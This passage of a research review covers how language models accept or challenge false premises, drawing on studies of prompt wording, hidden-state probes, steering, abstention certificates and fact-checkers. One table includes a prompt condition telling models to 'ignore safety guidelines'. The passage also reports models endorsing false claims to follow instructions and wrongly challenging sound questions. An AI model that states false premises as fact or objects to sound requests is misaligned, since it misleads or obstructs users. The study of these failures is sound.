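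The middle column overstates how often a user would see the problem. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten task versions of each request and counted the correction as lost if the model fully accepted the claim in any of them. A model that accepted a claim 20% of the time, independently on each of ten prompts, would accept it at least once 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The last column uses one prompt per claim, so it is a better guide to a single conversation. It still shows a large change for most models, since GPT-5.1 fully accepted only 0.7% of the claims when they appeared alone.

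The task prompts also discouraged corrections. Their wording included "no disclaimers needed" and "without any extra explanations or content", so a model that left out a correction may have been following instructions. To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues varied the instruction while keeping a limit of 50 words:

| Instruction | GPT-5.1, claims fully accepted | Gemini 3 Flash, claims fully accepted |
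|---|---|---|
| None beyond the word limit | 10.3% | 17.3% |
| Leave out extra explanations | 18.3% | 29.0% |
| No need to verify the basics | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Write text ready to paste into a paper | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| State it as fact, without caveats | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Ignore safety guidelines and do not question the premise | 38.0% | 75.3% |

Acceptance of false premises rose steeply as the instructions left less room for a correction. It fell at the last step, possibly because mentioning safety guidelines triggered the models' training against misuse.

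Obedience explains only part of this. A word limit does not forbid corrections, but adding one to the bare request raised full acceptance from 3.3% to 24.7% for DeepSeek and from 1.3% to 17.7% for Gemini. Lack of space was not the only reason. In a test where every prompt also asked the model to leave out extras, Gemini accepted 39.5% of the claims under a 3,000-word limit and 14.7% with no limit. Some models may treat any detailed specification as a sign that they should just complete the task.

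### Does the model register the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that the model still detects a false claim inside a task and fails only when it selects a response. They tested this on 134 claims that Qwen3.5 9B corrected when they appeared alone but accepted within a task. The hidden states for the claim's tokens were almost the same in both settings, with cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. Measurements of how improbable those tokens were under the model also correlated at 0.96 across the two settings.

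These measurements show that the model processes the same words similarly in both settings, but that would also be true of a correct claim. Neither the paper nor its appendices include true claims for comparison. The sentence with the right date, 2012, might have an equally high cosine and correlation, because unusual words are surprising wherever they appear. The correlation also doesn't measure the level of surprise, so it would be exactly 1 even if the task halved the surprise at every claim.

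A true-claim control would measure how much extra surprise the error causes. Suppose the model's surprise is 3.0 for the false date and 2.0 for the true one when the request appears alone, but 2.9 and 2.8 inside the task. Surprise at the false date has hardly changed, but the gap that could reveal the error has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.1. Chen and colleagues would see only the 3.0 and the 2.9, and conclude that the signal was still present inside the task.

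The evidence is stronger that the models had the relevant facts, because they corrected most claims that appeared alone. But a model can have a fact without comparing it with the claim while working on a task. Yuan and colleagues' experiments on attention heads suggest that a false detail can stop a model from retrieving a fact it has stored. In a finding that may be related, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the prompt's last token to the claim. In the early layers, this attention was only about 60% as strong when the claim was inside a task as when it appeared alone. This is consistent with the model failing to check the claim, as well as with their own explanation.

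For some claims, the model probably had no fact for comparison. The set includes invented events and nonexistent software versions, and a reply that called a claim unverifiable counted as a correction. Qwen3.5 9B accepted 68% of the claims about nonexistent versions in at least one task prompt, compared with 28% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person. Correcting a claim about a nonexistent version may depend on detecting an unfamiliar name, which is a different ability from detecting that a claim is false.

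### Steering towards correction

Chen and colleagues then computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for requests inside a task from the average for the same requests alone. They used 30 separate pairs of prompts and added the direction at layer 11 of 32 in Qwen3.5 9B. The model went from correcting none of the 134 claims to challenging 58.2% of them. An instruction to check facts raised the figure to only 20.5%.

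The starting point is zero because the test used only cases where the model had failed, so the score could only rise. In a smaller test on 20 claims, a random direction produced corrections for 10%, compared with 50% for the computed one, so most of the effect is specific to the computed direction. The 58.2% includes partial challenges, where the model expressed doubt but continued with the task.

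What the direction represents is less clear. All the prompts on one side of the subtraction were bare requests, while all those on the other side were embedded in a task, usually with an instruction to leave things out. The direction may therefore represent the absence of such instructions, and adding it may make the model disregard them. Subtracting activations for claims the model accepted from activations for claims it corrected, within the same kind of task prompt, could isolate recognition of the error.

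The experiment also leaves out true claims, so it doesn't show how often the steered model would object to a correct date. Steering also lowered Qwen's accuracy from 77.6% to 61.0% on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the correction rate on the same 134 claims from 39.6% to 53.7% under a stricter count, and the model's MMLU-Pro score rose.

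This is the closest anyone in this literature has come to steering a model into challenging false premises, but the direction used was not one that detects them. The missing experiment would add a direction that separates false-premise questions from sound ones, such as Wagner's from CREPE, at about its natural strength, and count how often the model challenges each kind of question.

### Answering compared with being asked

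A model may also fail to mention a problem that it would identify if asked. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 faulty science questions collected from students. The models received each question in three ways: with a plain request to answer it, with a hint that it might have issues, and with a direct request to say whether it did. The table shows how often the models identified the fault.

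| Model | Plain request | With a hint | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column looks like strong evidence that the models recognise faults, but every question in the test was faulty. A model that always said "yes" would score 100%. If h is the share of faulty questions a model flags and f is the share of sound ones, then treating each "yes" as a flag gives an AUROC of

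(1 + h − f) / 2

For Qwen2.5 72B, h is 0.95. If the model flagged 5% of sound questions, its AUROC would be 0.95, but if it flagged 60%, its AUROC would be 0.675, about as good as the best premise checks on CREPE. Without sound questions, we can't tell which figure is closer to its actual AUROC.

The faults also vary. Only 12% of questions in the full collection are classed as incorrect information, and the rest are inconsistent, nonsensical or incomplete. Some plain answers do not endorse the error. For example, one question combines the false claim that quenching and tempering, two ways of treating metal, are the same with a request to explain how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without addressing the claim. Ahn and colleagues examined 646 GPT-4 failures and attribute about a quarter to answering only the part of the question that makes sense, and about 35% to doing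 the arithmetic without checking whether the situation is possible.

Training can close much of this gap. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B on its own replies to faulty questions, including its diagnoses when asked directly, and trained it to choose between diagnosing and answering before writing anything else. Its success rate with a plain request rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. Because the model produced the diagnoses itself, the improvement did not depend on knowledge from a stronger model.

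Since all the training questions were faulty, the model could also have learned to object more often to any question. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult but sound science questions, barely changed (34.2% before training and 33.9% after), which suggests that it did not object to everything. A second version, trained on GPT-4's replies, wrongly diagnosed a fault in about 13% of a set of sound questions about causes, but in none of the GPQA questions.

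Ahn and colleagues measured the gap between how a model answers a question and how it responds when asked about that question. Wagner's probes did better than models that were asked directly. Training a model to include in its answers the diagnoses it gives when asked would therefore not recover anything the probes detect beyond those diagnoses.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them more opportunity to check a premise, but evidence from 2025 suggests that they often don't. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. This may be because the training mostly rewards correct answers to problems that have one. The average covers every kind of unanswerable question in their test suite, so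 the effect on false premises alone could be larger or smaller.

Liu and colleagues claim that reasoning models recognise unsolvable maths problems without saying so. Like the other claims in this section, this one needs evidence that the representation, at its normal strength, affects the reply.

More recent models still accept some false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the false premises in the company's test, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures are not comparable with earlier results.

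These rates are well below the 99.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved on Chen and colleagues' bare requests, although Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are newer models. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's questions are harder, since Sonnet's near-perfect score left almost no room for better models to score higher.

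## Whether the probe is good enough to use

People can use a probe's score even if the model ignores the signal that the probe reads. They can use it to choose which questions get an instruction to look for false assumptions, or which questions the model should leave unanswered. Wagner tried both on CREPE.

### Letting the probe choose which questions to challenge

The first experiment was a pilot with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions, all from the half of the CREPE sample not used to train the probe. Wagner calls it pre-registered because the script already contained the hypotheses, the design and the conditions for abandoning the idea before it was run.

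The models answered the questions under two prompts. The usual prompt told them to answer in a few words. The challenge prompt added that if a question contained a false assumption, they should briefly say what was wrong with it instead of answering. The table shows how often the models challenged each kind of question, depending on which questions got the challenge prompt.

| Questions given the challenge prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, false premise | Llama 3.1 8B, sound | Qwen2.5 7B, false premise | Qwen2.5 7B, sound |
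|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

When every question came with the challenge prompt, Llama objected to more than half of the sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen objected to sound questions slightly more often than to false-premise ones. The probe made both models much more selective, but they then failed to challenge well over half of the false premises.

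The random figures are 35% of the figures for challenging everything, so they are what chance selection would produce on average and not a separate measurement. The zeros in the top row are also misleading, because Wagner counted only explicit denials of a premise, which are unlikely in answers of a few words. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B, when answering normally, fully or mostly corrected 24% of CREPE's false premises and challenged only about 2% of sound questions.

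A challenge also has to identify the error correctly. Wagner compared the models' replies under the challenge prompt with CREPE's written corrections, using a program that judges whether one text supports another. By this test, Llama correctly challenged 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen 61%. These figures include some replies that the stricter count of explicit denials missed. Of Llama's explicit denials, 53% passed the test. Some of the rest were confident but wrong corrections, and others were probably good corrections whose wording the program failed to match.

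### How many challenges would be justified

Half of the pilot's questions had false premises, compared with about a quarter in CREPE as a whole. For 1,000 questions at CREPE's natural rate, with 250 false premises, the pilot's rates give these results:

| Model | Questions given the challenge prompt | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged | Challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
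| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 185 | 428 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chosen by the probe | 105 | 105 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All | 190 | 585 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chosen by the probe | 103 | 120 | 46% |

The last column is the precision of the challenges. Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples it, but for Llama it rises from 30% to 50%, or from 56% to 75% if half the questions have false premises. The number that reaches three is the ratio of the two challenge rates, which goes from 74/57 = 1.3 to 42/14 = 3.0. This ratio determines precision only in combination with how common false premises are:

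odds that a challenge is justified = (false-premise questions / sound questions) × (challenge rate on false premises / challenge rate on sound questions)

At CREPE's natural rate, the first factor is 1/3. Challenging everything gives odds of 1.3/3 = 0.43, a precision of 30%. With the probe, the odds are 3/3 = 1, so half of the challenges are justified.

The estimate that 50% of challenges are justified is uncertain, because the 14% rate of false challenges on sound questions is based on only about 17 cases. Allowing for chance error in both rates gives a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 62%. If Llama's corrections are as accurate on the questions the probe chooses as on the others, the comparison program would confirm the corrections in about 55 of the 105 justified challenges, or only about a quarter of all 210 challenges.

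For Qwen, the better comparison is with normal answering. At the rates Wang and colleagues measured, Qwen would correct about 60 of the 250 false premises and challenge around 15 of the 750 sound questions. The probe would add about 43 challenges to false premises and 105 to sound questions. This comparison is rough because the two studies graded replies differently. Wang and colleagues counted only accurate corrections, while the 103 challenges to false premises in the table include inaccurate ones.

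### Withholding answers under a risk limit

In the other experiment, the model answered a question only if the probe rated it safe enough. Wagner wanted a risk certificate, a guarantee at 95% confidence that the model would answer no more than 15% of false-premise questions. This required splitting the CREPE sample into four parts: one to train the probe, one to choose a threshold, one to check whether that threshold could be certified, and one to test the result.

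The certification part contained 77 false-premise questions. If k of them get through, the highest plausible rate is the value p for which

P(at most k of 77 get through, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

The certificate requires p to be at most 0.15. If no false-premise questions get through, p is 0.038. If six get through, p is just under the limit, and if seven do, it is over. So a threshold can be certified at 15% only if it lets through at most 8% of this small sample. With ten times as many questions, it could let through about 13%.

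| Model | Sound questions answered | False-premise questions answered | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13% | 7% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% | 9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 9% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 8% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27% | 7% | No |

The percentages come from the test part. The 14B model did well there, but it had failed certification because eight of the 77 questions went undetected.

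The four models with certificates answered only 9% to 25% of sound questions. Out of 1,000 questions with CREPE's natural rate of false premises, Llama would answer about 188 sound questions and 19 with false premises, and leave the other 793 unanswered. The share of answered questions with a false premise would fall from 25% to 9%, but few people would accept a question-answering system that doesn't answer about four out of five questions.

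Certificates are also hard to obtain. Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits for each of the four smaller models, and 45 to 55 of the splits per model produced a certificate. Those certificates were reliable, since the test rate exceeded 15% in at most 3.8% of them. However, the guarantee covers only questions like those in the sample, so it would not carry over to another forum or subject.

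More data would help only to a point, because the probe itself is too weak. Assume again that the scores of each class form a bell curve of the same width. A detector with AUROC A that lets through a share α of false-premise questions can answer at most this share of sound ones:

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

With α = 0.15, a model that used the best CREPE direction (AUROC 0.78) to decide which questions to answer would answer about 52% of sound questions, even with a perfectly set threshold. Answering 90% of them would require an AUROC of about 0.95.

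### The cost of false challenges

False premises are probably rarer in ordinary use than in CREPE. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13%. With so few questions, the true share could be from about 8% to 21%. If it is 13%, only 31% of Llama's challenges would be justified with the probe, compared with 16% without it.

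Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on catching false premises and neglected the harm to everyone else's questions. They tested methods for catching false premises on four datasets and graded the replies to both kinds of question from 1 to 5. Methods that did better on false premises generally did worse on sound questions. These are some of the results for Gemini 3 Flash on CREPE:

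| Method | False premises fully corrected | Sound questions treated as entirely normal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question, with no check | 70% | 100% |
| First decide whether the question has a false assumption | 81% | 37% |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 81% | 86% |
| List the question's assumptions and check each with web search | 71% | 93% |
| List the assumptions and have MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, compare them with four retrieved passages | 70% | 65% |

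Asking Gemini to decide first would correct about 28 more false premises per 1,000 CREPE questions, but Gemini would also wrongly challenge about 450 of the 750 that have no false premise. The tuned prompt is a much better compromise, though an automatic procedure wrote it to score well with the same Gemini grader that produced these results.

To estimate quality in ordinary use, Wang and colleagues weighted the average grades by how common each kind of question is:

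0.13 × (grade on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (grade on sound questions)

By this measure, answering with no check was best on all four datasets. For Gemini on CREPE, the published results imply scores of about 4.85 out of 5 with no check, 4.56 with the tuned prompt and 3.08 when Gemini decides first.

The formula gives equal weight to a point lost on either kind of question, which may be wrong. Correcting a patient's false belief about a treatment could justify several unnecessary objections. Wang and colleagues also expect false premises to be more common in medicine and law. If 13% of questions have false premises, the tuned prompt breaks even only if a point on a false-premise question counts about six times as much as a point on a sound one. For the method in which Gemini decides first, it would have to count about 29 times as much.

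### Checking the facts separately

A separate checker looks up each of a question's assumptions in outside sources. It works with models whose hidden states are private, and it identifies which assumption is wrong, whereas a probe gives only a score for the whole question. However, it also tends to reject true assumptions.

Wang and colleagues tested this step alone by giving checkers assumptions already identified and labelled true or false. Some came from questions about cancer, and the others from artificial questions built from facts in Wikidata, an online database. One assumption from the artificial questions was that Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

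| Checker | Evidence | Cancer, false claims rejected | Cancer, true claims accepted | Wikidata, false claims rejected | Wikidata, true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Four passages | 95% | 27% | 95% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 96% | 16% | 92% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four passages | 97% | 13% | 97% | 32% |
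| MiniCheck | Four passages | 99% | 10% | 97% | 40% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject claims they cannot prove. Retrieval helps little if the passages don't mention the claim, and web search barely improved Gemini's results. The problem grows with the number of assumptions in a question. If a checker accepts 76% of true claims and its errors are independent, a question with three true assumptions passes only 44% of the time (0.76³).

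Qwen called most true claims false here, although it rated most CREPE questions as sound when asked to check their premises. The claims came from different datasets, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the difference, but a model's tendency to approve or object clearly isn't fixed. Anyone using its answers would need to test them on sound questions as well as false-premise ones.

A probe could also select which questions go to a checker, which would give the checker fewer chances to reject true claims. None of these studies tested that combination.

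### What a probe needs in practice

Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the hidden state and scoring it takes one weighted sum. However, the user must be able to read that state, which is possible with openly available models but usually not with a commercial model that returns only text. Each probe is also fitted to a single model, so a new version of the model needs a new probe. Changing the prompt can also change what the probe detects.

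Collecting labelled questions takes more work. Wagner used a sample of 1,000 for the risk limits, and Lavi and colleagues used 2,000 from each dataset to find a direction and set its threshold. The false-premise and sound questions should come from the same source. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on false-premise questions about cancer and sound questions from a different dataset, the model then challenged every sound question about cancer. It had probably learned to detect the subject instead of the false premise. A probe trained on such data could fail in the same way.

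A threshold chosen on one dataset also may not work on another, because scores can shift between datasets, as they did for Lavi and colleagues' directions. Resetting the threshold requires labelled examples from the new setting, which someone deploying a detector may not have.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) used probes to block answers to unanswerable questions in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The questions were maths problems with missing information, SQuAD 2.0 questions about passages, and questions from SelfAware. For each kind, the researchers trained the probe on the other kinds and replaced the model's answer with a refusal whenever the probe's estimated probability that the question was unanswerable exceeded 50%.

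This raised the share of questions handled correctly by 15 to 21 percentage points compared with no intervention. But a one-line instruction to abstain when a question can't be answered did 5 to 9 points better still. In the two models that Kamiński and colleagues examined more closely, the probe blocked 94% to 99% of the maths problems, whether or not they had an answer, and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within each dataset, it nearly always ranked questions better than chance, so the threshold was the main problem. No single threshold for all the datasets did as well as the instruction.

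These were not false-premise questions, and a simple instruction worked badly on false-premise questions in Wagner's pilot. But the threshold problem would affect any probe used on questions unlike its training data. Kamiński and colleagues advise against deploying their probes as a safeguard.
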